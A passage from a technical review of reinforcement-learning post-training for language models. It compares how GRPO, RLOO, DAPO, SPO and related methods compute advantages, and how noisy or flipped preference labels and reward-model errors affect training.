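| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A group with one success thus has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, compared with 44% without the division.

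Giving a lone success a large advantage is useful if the success is real, because correct answers to hard problems are rare. But GRPO gives a false success the same advantage of 2.65, and on hard problems false successes can outnumber true ones. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, 71% of the recorded successes are false. RLOO also reinforces false successes. Its advantage is 1 for a lone success and 0.57 for a success in an even split, a ratio of 1.75 compared with 2.65 for GRPO. Dropping the division therefore reduces the extra weight on lone successes but does not remove it. S-GRPO and other noise-corrected versions of GRPO deal with wrong rewards more directly.

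### Dropping the division or skipping groups

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives questions different weights, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a "question-level difficulty bias". In a large group, the division multiplies the gradient of a question's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. An improvement of one percentage point counts about five times as much on a question with a 1% or 99% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate.

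The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes it the same as RLOO apart from a constant factor, so small reward noise stays small. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length, which reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

Most of the evidence that dropping the division is safe comes from tasks where a program checks the answer. *Shrinking the Variance* reports that later work found the division biases the objective without improving results, and the paper's main experiments omit it. GRPO ranked first in earlier comparisons on Reddit summaries and on mathematics, but the other methods differed from it in more than the division.

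DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) keeps the division but discards groups in which every reward is the same, since their gradient is zero. It samples other groups in their place to fill the batch with groups that contribute. In a GRPO run by Xu and Ding, the share of responses in identical-reward groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training, so there can be many groups to replace.

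Replacing them takes a lot of sampling. If the policy keeps answering one question until it has at least one success and one failure, Xu and Ding calculate that it needs an average of

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

answers. This is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, relates that DAPO beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the AIME mathematics competition in half the steps. But DAPO changes other parts of GRPO too, and Xu and Ding point out that such step counts cover only the updates. The number of sampling steps is normally several times higher, for example five times.

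The discarded groups waste computation, but they can add little variance even when they are common. In the two-reply example with rewards of 1 and 0 and p = 0.1, 43% of groups of eight contain only failures, yet the variance of RLOO's estimate is only 4% higher than it would be with the exact mean reward as the baseline. The increase is small because a group of eight failures carries little information when most replies fail.

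Skipping groups doesn't protect against false successes either. If a problem is too hard for the policy and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one false success, and the filter keeps exactly those groups. With a learned reward model, the filter rarely removes a group, because two different responses almost never get the same score. The four equally good replies with noise of 0.05 would all stay in the batch.

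### Why rewards need to vary

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a small spread of rewards can be a defect of the reward model, as well as a possible reason to give a prompt little weight. They study reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards given to a policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses.

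Reward variance is different from the variance of a gradient estimate, which comes from using a limited number of samples. Reward variance is there even if one could compute the gradient exactly, and the policy cannot learn without it. Subtracting the mean reward from the exact gradient gives ∇J = E[(r − E[r]) s], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits its length:

|∇J|² ≤ Var(r) · E[|s|²]

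If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the expected gradient is nearly zero, however many samples the training run uses. In the two-reply example, the two sides are equal.

Independent rating noise with variance σ² adds σ² E[|s|²] / K to the variance of a gradient estimate from K samples. Since |∇J|² is at most Var(r) E[|s|²], this added variance is at least σ² / (K Var(r)) times the squared gradient. With σ = 1 and a reward variance of 0.1, it takes at least ten samples to reduce the noise variance to the size of the squared gradient, and usually many more, because the gradient tends to be well below its limit.

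Razin and colleagues prove that a small gradient doesn't grow quickly once training starts, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this lower bound is 10 times higher. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

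### A perfectly accurate but slow teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give all likely responses scores between 0.500 and 0.501, which would make training extremely slow. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly, as long as it scores one good response far above all the others.

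They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, played the part of the true reward and labelled the training pairs. Five new reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth was ArmoRM itself with the scores for half of the prompts multiplied by 0.001, which keeps every ranking but removes nearly all the differences on those prompts. After rescaling each model's scores to the same overall spread, the researchers measured:

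| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

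Rescaling sets the overall variance to 1, so a reward variance of 0.630 means 63% of the variation is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and a baseline for each prompt removes it.

The policies were trained with RLOO, using two responses per prompt. The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but gave rewards with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the policies that used learned reward models levelled off sooner, and their true reward could fall as they exploited the models' errors.

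After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of reward variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. In four repeats with a smaller policy, the correlation with reward variance was between 0.26 and 0.41. The low-variance problem is well established, but reward variance alone is only a rough guide to how much a reward model will improve a policy.

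One reason is that a reward model's errors also increase reward variance, and high variance speeds up training towards those errors too. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four publicly available reward models. With Pythia-1B as the policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in its own score, 0.47, but the smallest gain in true reward, 0.11. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had lower variance and higher accuracy, and produced a gain of 0.32 in its own score and 0.18 in true reward.

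### The case for keeping the division

The best argument for GRPO's division by the standard deviation is the reward model that ranks responses perfectly but trains the policy slowly because its scores barely differ. If a reward model multiplies all the scores for a prompt by 0.001, their standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the change. Under GRPO, the perfect-ranking model should therefore train the policy about as well as the true reward does. Razin and colleagues did not test this. They repeated only the experiment with public reward models under GRPO, and the best reward model again depended on the policy.

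Multiplying every reward by the same constant does not have this benefit. It raises the reward variance but also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate, and it did not change the results in preliminary experiments. GRPO helps because it scales each prompt's rewards separately, but this also makes it harmful when there is nothing to learn from a prompt. A standard deviation of 0.05 could come from real differences that the reward model has compressed or from pure error, and GRPO divides by it in either case.

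A second reward model trained on other labels would help show whether small score differences within a group are error. If the two models' rankings of the group are unrelated, the differences are probably error. Scoring the same responses again would help less, because it would only add new noise.

Another argument concerns extreme errors. Suppose the third email receives a score of 21 instead of 1.0:

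| Correct reward | Received reward | RLOO | GRPO | Robust version (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | −5.60 | −0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −7.73 | −0.67 | −1.15 |
| 1.0 | 21 | 20.00 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −6.67 | −0.58 | −0.67 |

RLOO gives the wrongly scored email an advantage of 20, about 19 times the largest advantage in the correct group. With GRPO, no advantage in a group of four can exceed √3 ≈ 1.73, however large the error, so a single bad score is much less dangerous.

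The protection also shrinks the differences among the correctly scored responses. Under GRPO, the gap between the best and worst emails was 2.83 with correct scores, and the error reduced it to 0.18. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that all these differences approach zero as the error grows. The policy learns to imitate the outlier and to avoid the other responses almost equally.

### Outlier-resistant scaling

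Li, Tian and colleagues show that replacing the mean with something less sensitive to outliers, such as a median, isn't enough if the method still divides the raw differences by one shared number. If that number stays small, the outlier's advantage grows without limit, and if it grows with the outlier, the other differences still disappear.

Their method, RoVR-GSPO (September 2026), also limits each difference before it computes the scale. It first finds a robust centre for the group, which is 1.53 in the email example. Each difference u from the centre then becomes

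u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

which is close to u when u is small and never exceeds κ. Finally, the method divides by the root mean square of these limited differences. With κ = 1, the gap between the best and worst emails is 1.53, about half of what it was without the error, and the outlier's advantage is 1.44.

To test this, the researchers took 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses and added an error to one score in each. When the error was four times the overall standard deviation, ordinary scaling kept 14.5% of the original contrast among the other responses, and the robust version kept 52.9%. When it was 16 times, they kept 3.6% and 52.0%. A robust centre without the limit did no better than ordinary scaling. These errors are extreme, since even the smaller one was about 28 times the typical standard deviation within a group.

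The benefit in actual training was smaller. With a learned reward model, robust reward scaling raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.00 point over three runs. Two thirds of that came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose by 3.3 points, or one more correct answer out of 30. The full method gained 3.97 points, but it also computes PPO's probability ratio differently, and that change alone gained 2.20 points. The evidence that reward outliers hindered ordinary training is therefore weak.

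Robust scaling makes almost no difference for right-or-wrong rewards, because it detects extreme values and neither 0 nor 1 is extreme. In a group of eight that the method treats as a single block, a lone success still has an advantage of 2.65, whether it is a real success or a grading error.

### Baselines from earlier steps

Xu and Ding's alternative to the noisy group mean, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), samples one response per prompt and remembers how earlier responses to the same prompt did. For rewards of 0 or 1, it keeps a discounted count of successes, α, and of failures, β:

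α ← ρα + r, β ← ρβ + (1 − r), baseline = α / (α + β)

The algorithm uses the baseline from before the current response, so the gradient stays unbiased at this step. The discount ρ ranges from 0.875 to 0.96 and is lower when the policy has changed more since it last answered the prompt. Eight responses from the initial policy provide the baseline's starting value.

If every rating contains fresh noise, this baseline adds little more. With a constant ρ, noise in the running estimate increases the variance from rating noise by 2% to 7%, compared with 14% for RLOO with eight responses. But the running estimate can be out of date if the policy has improved since it last attempted the prompt.

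SPO still divides by a standard deviation, but it computes a single one for the whole batch. A prompt whose responses are all equally good therefore keeps its low weight, and developers don't have to adjust the learning rate to the scale of the reward. SPO protects against outliers much less than GRPO does, because an advantage can reach √2047, or about 45, in a batch of 2,048 responses.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each batch had 256 prompts with eight responses each for GRPO, and 2,048 prompts with one response each for SPO. On five competition benchmarks, a majority vote over 32 answers was right 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. SPO also chooses prompts of medium difficulty more often, so the gain in majority votes may not come from the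 baseline. However, removing the baseline caused a large drop in a smaller test, which shows that some baseline is necessary when each prompt has only one response.

Xu and Ding also report that GRPO's advantages had a higher variance than raw rewards after they excluded groups whose responses all received the same reward. Excluding these groups exaggerates the problem, because rewards differ within every remaining group, and the advantages there would vary more than average even with a perfect baseline.

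### Baselines from other prompts

The baseline in *Shrinking the Variance* draws on other prompts in the batch instead:

baseline = (1 − λ) × mean of the other responses to this prompt + λ × mean over other prompts

The best weight is approximately

λ = v / (v + u)

where v is the average variance of rewards within a prompt divided by k − 1, and u is the variance of the true means between prompts. Suppose the variance is 0.15 within prompts and 0.10 between them. With four responses per prompt, v is 0.05 and λ is about 0.33. With 16 responses, λ is only 0.09, because the prompt's own mean is then more reliable.

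Fresh rating noise increases v, and noise with a variance of 0.25 would raise λ from 0.33 to 0.57 in the example with four responses. The published procedure estimates λ from the rewards in the batch, so it adapts to the noise without a separate measurement. It adapts less than it should because it estimates u from the observed means, which include sampling error. In the same example, it would give a λ of about 0.21 without noise and 0.33 with it.

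On grade-school mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the combined baseline reached 55.2% accuracy with two responses per prompt and 58.9% with eight. The best of five other baselines reached 54.8% and 58.3%. In the chat tests with Llama, the combined baseline raised RLOO's win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on one benchmark, from 5.6% to 7.4% on a harder one, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing.

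The paper also reports that gradient variance was 11% to 67% lower than with RLOO in four training runs. A better estimate of the mean probably explains only part of the larger reductions. If rewards are unrelated to the length of the score vector, even the exact mean lowers RLOO's variance by at most 1/k for k responses, or 25% for four and 50% for two. The two methods also produced different policies during training, and a policy that puts more of its probability on a few responses has lower gradient variance under any baseline.

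## 2024 to 2026: what wrong preference labels do

Group-based methods don't correct errors in the reward model's scores, which are based on preference labels that are sometimes wrong. The harm a wrong label does to the policy depends on how it changes the scores.

### How flipped labels shrink the reward

Suppose every label flips with the same probability ρ, whatever the prompt and the responses. A label can then favour response A for two reasons: the rater preferred A and the label did not flip, or the rater preferred B and it did. If Δ is the true gap between the rewards of A and B, then

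P(label favours A) = (1 − ρ) sigmoid(Δ) + ρ (1 − sigmoid(Δ)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) sigmoid(Δ)

The sigmoid already allows for the ordinary inconsistency that Zeng and colleagues describe. Flips come on top of this and affect obvious choices too.

Standard reward model training does not account for flipped labels. With unlimited labels, the model learns the gap whose sigmoid equals the probability that a label favours A, flips included. At ρ = 0.2 and a true gap of 2, the share of labels for A falls from 88% to 73%, so the learned gap is ln(0.728 / 0.272), or about 0.99. Even if every rater prefers A, 20% of the labels favour B, which limits the learned gap to ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

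| True gap | Learned gap, ρ = 0.1 | Learned gap, ρ = 0.2 | Learned gap, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

As long as ρ is below 0.5, the better response still ranks higher. Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ρ of their true size, and large gaps shrink more.

The shrinkage in the learned reward is a fairly mild problem for the policy because it acts much like a stronger KL penalty. With β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, the best policy favours the response whose true reward is 2 higher by 7.4 to 1 under the true reward and by 2.7 to 1 under the learned one. A developer can compensate by lowering β. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also cancels most of the shrinkage.

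The limit of 1.39 applies when a gap depends only on the labels for that pair. A reward model gives each response a single score, so its gaps must add up. Suppose three responses have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, and raters compare all three pairs equally often. At ρ = 0.2, fitting each pair separately would give gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No set of scores can produce all three, because the two smaller gaps add up to 1.98. The best fit puts adjacent responses 0.79 apart and the highest and lowest 1.58 apart, which is above the limit.

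If some pairs are missing, even the order can change. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the labels compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The reward model then places A 1.38 above D. It also places B 0.99 above C and C 0.99 above D, which puts B 1.98 above D and therefore ahead of A. Comparing every pair the same number of times prevents this.

Label flips do more damage when their rate differs between responses. Suppose two replies are equally good, but one is longer. If 30% of the labels favoring the shorter reply flip and none of those favoring the longer one do, the longer reply wins 65% of the labels, a lead of 0.62 in log-odds. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that lead more precise but does not remove the systematic bias.

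### How a wrong label becomes a lasting error

Even uniform flips do not cancel exactly when the number of labels is limited. Suppose that opening with "Great question!" makes a reply worse by 1 point, so that 73% of raters would choose the same reply without it. With ten comparisons between replies that differ only in this phrase, the chance that most labels mark the reply with the phrase as better is about 3% without flips and 11% at ρ = 0.2. With 100 comparisons, the chance at ρ = 0.2 falls to about 0.1%.

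If six of the ten labels favour the phrase, the reward model learns a value of +0.41 for it instead of −1. Every reply that opens with the phrase gets this bonus, in every batch. Sampling 800 replies per prompt instead of eight gives RLOO a more precise estimate of how much the phrase adds to the score, but that estimate is still close to +0.41, so larger groups train the policy toward the wrong behaviour more reliably. At β = 0.1, if replies with and without the phrase start out equally likely, the best policy under the learned reward uses the phrase 58 times as often as it omits it. Under the true reward, the best policy would omit the phrase 22,000 times as often as it used it.

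A reward model makes many such errors, overrating some features of responses and underrating others. Training makes the overrated features more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the average error on the policy's responses grows even though the reward model doesn't change.

More labels help, but flips make each one less informative. For two responses of nearly equal quality, n labels with flip rate ρ carry as much information about the quality gap as (1 − 2ρ)² n labels without flips. Compared with having no flips, a developer needs 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times as many at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

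### How often raters disagree

Agreement between raters is easy to measure, but it is not accuracy. If two raters independently err at rate ρ around the same correct answer, they agree with probability (1 − ρ)² + ρ². The 73% agreement in the InstructGPT project would then mean that about 16% of the labels are wrong, not 27%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, which would mean about a quarter of the labels are wrong.

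In recent papers, how often annotators agree varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), people who could answer "A", "B" or "tie" agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators with four possible answers all agreed on 39% of the items and all differed on 8%, so any given pair agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% by chance. Persuasiveness is even harder to judge. Pairs of people in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed on 56% of these judgements, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human judges agreed on about a quarter of the data.

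Much of this disagreement is about whether either answer is better. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five annotators compare 120 pairs of answers and measured an alpha of 0.47, after dropping a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

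People also sometimes give a different answer when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons with a strong preference.

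AI-written labels contain errors too. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites published error rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on one benchmark, 15% to over 41% for AI raters and 21% to 37% for reward models. The language models in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but they may share similar training and the same biases.

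Automatic estimates of label errors can be too high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* applied Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions, to five public datasets. Cleanlab flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in three of them, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, any model would mispredict at least 48% of them. Yet one of the reward models that Gao and colleagues list mispredicts only 26%. Cleanlab must therefore be flagging many labels that are hard to predict but not wrong.

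### Experiments with DPO

Most experiments that corrupt preference labels train the policy with DPO, which learns from the labels directly. These experiments are good evidence of how much information wrong labels destroy, but not of how REINFORCE behaves.

Gao and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true preferences, and trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, with DPO on Reddit summaries and helpfulness dialogues. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong in three ways: random flips, errors that are more likely when two responses are close in reward, and normally distributed noise added to the rewards that determine the label.

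Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the starting model at an error rate of 45%, but lost to it at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The steeper drop at high error rates is consistent with the calculation above, in which a label at a 40% error rate is worth only 4% of a clean one.

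The three types of error did about equal harm at the same error rate. But in all three, the chance of an error depends at most on how good the two responses are, so none of them favours a particular kind of response, such as a longer one.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested DPO-type methods on label errors linked to length, using Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's HH dialogues. Dr.DPO, a version of DPO that models noise explicitly, performed worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is fragile, declined smoothly. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the flip probability also depended on features of the pair, and both DPO and a related method, SimPO, deteriorated rapidly as flips became more common. A version of DPO that learned the flip probabilities deteriorated much less. Methods that model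 label errors therefore need a roughly correct model of which pairs are likely to be mislabeled.

Sensitivity to wrong labels also depends on the loss function. When *ROPO* (2024) flipped 20% of the labels at random, the win rate fell by 14.4% for DPO and by 5.0% for IPO, a related method whose loss limits how far apart it pushes two responses. It fell by at most 2.4% for ROPO, which filters pairs whose labels look wrong.

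### Experiments with reward models, PPO and GRPO

Reward models are fairly robust to random errors in their labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model with some of the labels replaced by random ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. Some random labels are right by chance, so fewer labels were wrong than were random. The paper did not train a policy, which matters because training can push a policy toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

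In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without updating the policy. The policy was Pythia-1.4B, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels for 46,000 prompts, with the labels either all correct or 25% wrong.

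With the wrong labels and a single reward model, PPO over-optimised, and the true reward eventually fell. A KL coefficient of 0.2 prevented this but substantially reduced the true reward that PPO achieved. Coste and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25% because human raters often disagree that much. By the agreement formula, though, 25% disagreement implies a flip rate of about 15%, so their test was harsher than they intended.

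Wang and colleagues studied errors already in the data, again with PPO. They trained ten reward models on the HH labels in different random orders and averaged the models' scores for each pair. In about 25% of the pairs, the response the rater had rejected had the higher average score. In one of these pairs, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a useful list of study tips.

GPT-4's choices support this method of finding errors. GPT-4 agreed with the human label for 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest average gap across the ten models, 54% of those with an average gap near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the most negative average gap. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the training data with the most negative average gaps did worse than chance on the validation set.

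They then ran PPO without a KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply late in training and fluctuated. With reward models trained with the suspicious labels flipped or softened, the divergence rose steadily. GPT-4 also judged the resulting policies clearly better at handling harmful requests, though the improvement on ordinary requests was small. The experiment did not include a run with labels known to be correct, so it does not measure the total harm from the label errors.

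GRPO has been the subject of less work of this kind. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* trained reward models on safety labels, 20% of them flipped, and used each to train two 7-billion-parameter policies for 20 steps with four responses per prompt. One reward model learned from all the labels. The other, SelectiveRM, ignored labels that conflicted with those of similar responses. A language model then judged what percentage of the policies' responses to adversarial prompts were safe:

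| Test | Qwen2.5, all labels | Qwen2.5, SelectiveRM | Llama 2, all labels | Llama 2, SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 72.7 | 74.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 |
| FFT | 21.7 | 26.8 | 78.4 | 82.0 |
| DAN | 65.8 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

SelectiveRM did better in every case, but by 5 points at most, and on HarmBench with Qwen the difference is little more than sampling error. No policy was trained with clean labels, so the study does not show whether the flipped labels did much harm. Twenty training steps also give a policy little time to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

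No published experiment appears to train several of REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO, PPO and DPO on the same corrupted labels. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that earlier work on robustness concentrates on the reward model and largely leaves open how reward noise interacts with group-based updates. REINFORCE-style methods maximise the same scores as PPO, so they should move towards the same overrated responses, but whether they get there sooner or later than PPO is unknown. Ahmadian and colleagues added Gaussian noise to RLOO's rewards, but their test does not settle this because the noise was new each time.

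### When a less accurate reward model does better

Wrong labels can make a reward model less accurate, but accuracy only partly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this relationship with ten reward models based on Llama-3-8B, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true gain from best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the gain from PPO, and some reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

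With PPO, the reward model's accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test pairs compared very good responses with average ones. PPO changes the policy a lot, so the reward model's ability to recognise the best responses matters more than its ability to rank the bad ones. Accuracy also predicted the outcome better when the test set had more responses per prompt, even with the same annotation budget.

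Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. They trained three sizes of T5 with PPO to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance and from 64% to 77% for factuality.

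This result is weak evidence about the effect of wrong labels, because Chen and colleagues varied the number of training steps, not the quality of the labels. The reward models used to score the final policies were also correct only 70% to 78% of the time, so scoring error may explain some of the apparent paradox. But part of it may be real. For relevance and completeness, the best reward model gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, and Razin and colleagues showed that a policy learns slowly from even an accurate reward model if the rewards barely vary.

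### Smoothing, correcting and filtering labels

Label smoothing is a common remedy. Instead of treating a label as certain, it trains on a mixture of the label and its opposite:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × loss for the label + α × loss for the reversed label

On average, label smoothing has the same effect as flipping a share α of the labels, so it adds to the shrinkage from real flips. With ρ = 0.2, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 0.99 without smoothing and to 0.77 with α = 0.1. Smoothing helps when data is limited. Without it, a large reward model can keep widening the gap on a wrong label until it has memorised the label. With α = 0.1, the loss on a single label is lowest at a gap of 2.2, and widening the gap further increases the loss.

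A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO, and it works in the same way for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − ρ) × loss for the label − ρ × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ρ)

Averaged over flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label. At ρ = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Unlike smoothing, the correction uses a negative weight, which makes it risky. A model flexible enough to fit each label separately can keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gap without limit. This may be one reason neither smoothing nor correction gave DPO stable protection in the *ROPO* experiments.

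A safer method is to include the flip rate ρ in the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that 10% of answers were random. The predicted probability is then ρ + (1 − 2ρ) sigmoid(gap), and the reward model can fit the true gap. A label that contradicts a large predicted gap also has much less influence. With ρ = 0.05, if the reward model scores the rejected response 5 points higher than the preferred one, the label has about a ninth of the influence it would have in ordinary training.

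Other methods look for the wrong labels. Gao and colleagues removed pairs on which a model had low confidence, which significantly improved the policy for some types of error, while a stronger KL penalty and more dropout generally did not help. Wang and colleagues reversed the most suspicious fifth of the HH labels, which made the reward model more accurate than leaving them alone. But such filters flag labels that depart from the general pattern. If most raters like long answers too much, the filter will keep their labels and may discard the few that correct for it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* acknowledges this limit for errors that resemble real preferences.

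Paying several people to rate each pair avoids the need to guess which labels are wrong. For an obvious choice with ρ = 0.2, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 10% with three raters and 6% with five. For a close choice, the majority of three votes carries only as much information as 2.25 single votes, so it is better to train on all three. As in the translation experiments, a fixed budget is often better spent on new items than on repeated ratings. Repeated ratings are most useful for test sets and for estimating the flip rate that the corrections above require.

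### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models so that an error in one has less effect. Coste and colleagues used five models and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose the five models score a reply 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. The mean is 1.4, the lowest score is 0.9, and the mean minus λ times the variance is 1.08 when λ is 0.5. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance term removes most of the outlier's influence.

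With 25% of the labels wrong, ensembles raised the final true reward from best-of-n sampling by up to about 75% over the average single reward model, compared with about 30% when all labels were correct. Using the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation, but the cautious rules did not. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance.

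Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave a single reward model three output layers. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO against this model reached a true reward similar to one trained against three separate reward models.

In both studies, the ensemble's members learned from the same labels. Coste and colleagues changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. If the variance of a single model's error is v_labels + v_seed, the variance for the mean of m such models is

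v_labels + v_seed / m

The first part remains because all the ensemble members learned from the same flipped labels. They may also all make the same error, in which case even the lowest score is too high. Training each member on labels from different raters would make label errors show up as disagreement between members, but each member would have fewer labels to learn from. Biases that all raters share would remain.

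### Averaging over everyone who answered

People can also disagree when all of their answers are correct. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained language models to answer Reddit users' requests for recommendations, such as films. In their film dataset, each request gets replies from 5.3 people on average, and 88% of the titles are recommended by only one of them. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one person's reply for each training example and rewards the titles in the model's list that also appear in that reply. It compares eight lists at each position and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

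A good list can therefore score badly because the method happened to pick someone with different taste. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons, all eight lists received the same reward, so the method could learn nothing from those comparisons.

Unlike a reward model's errors, this noise changes whenever the method picks another reply to the same request, because the reward depends on which reply it picks. Li and colleagues removed it by computing the advantages separately for each person who replied and then averaging them. With Qwen3.5-2B, this raised recall@20, the share of people's suggestions that appear in the model's top 20, by 0.93 percentage points over three runs. Rank-GRPO scored about 21%.

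A simpler version, ReMaRk, rewards a title if anyone suggested it and samples every request equally often. It gained 1.57 points after 2,000 steps, and across the models and datasets it needed 25% to 53% of the steps to match Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step validation score. With longer training, the lead shrank to 0.14 points on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.08 on a 9-billion one, both within the margin of error, but was still 0.83 on a 4-billion one. These results broadly agree with the expectation that removing fresh noise should mostly speed up training rather than change where it ends up.

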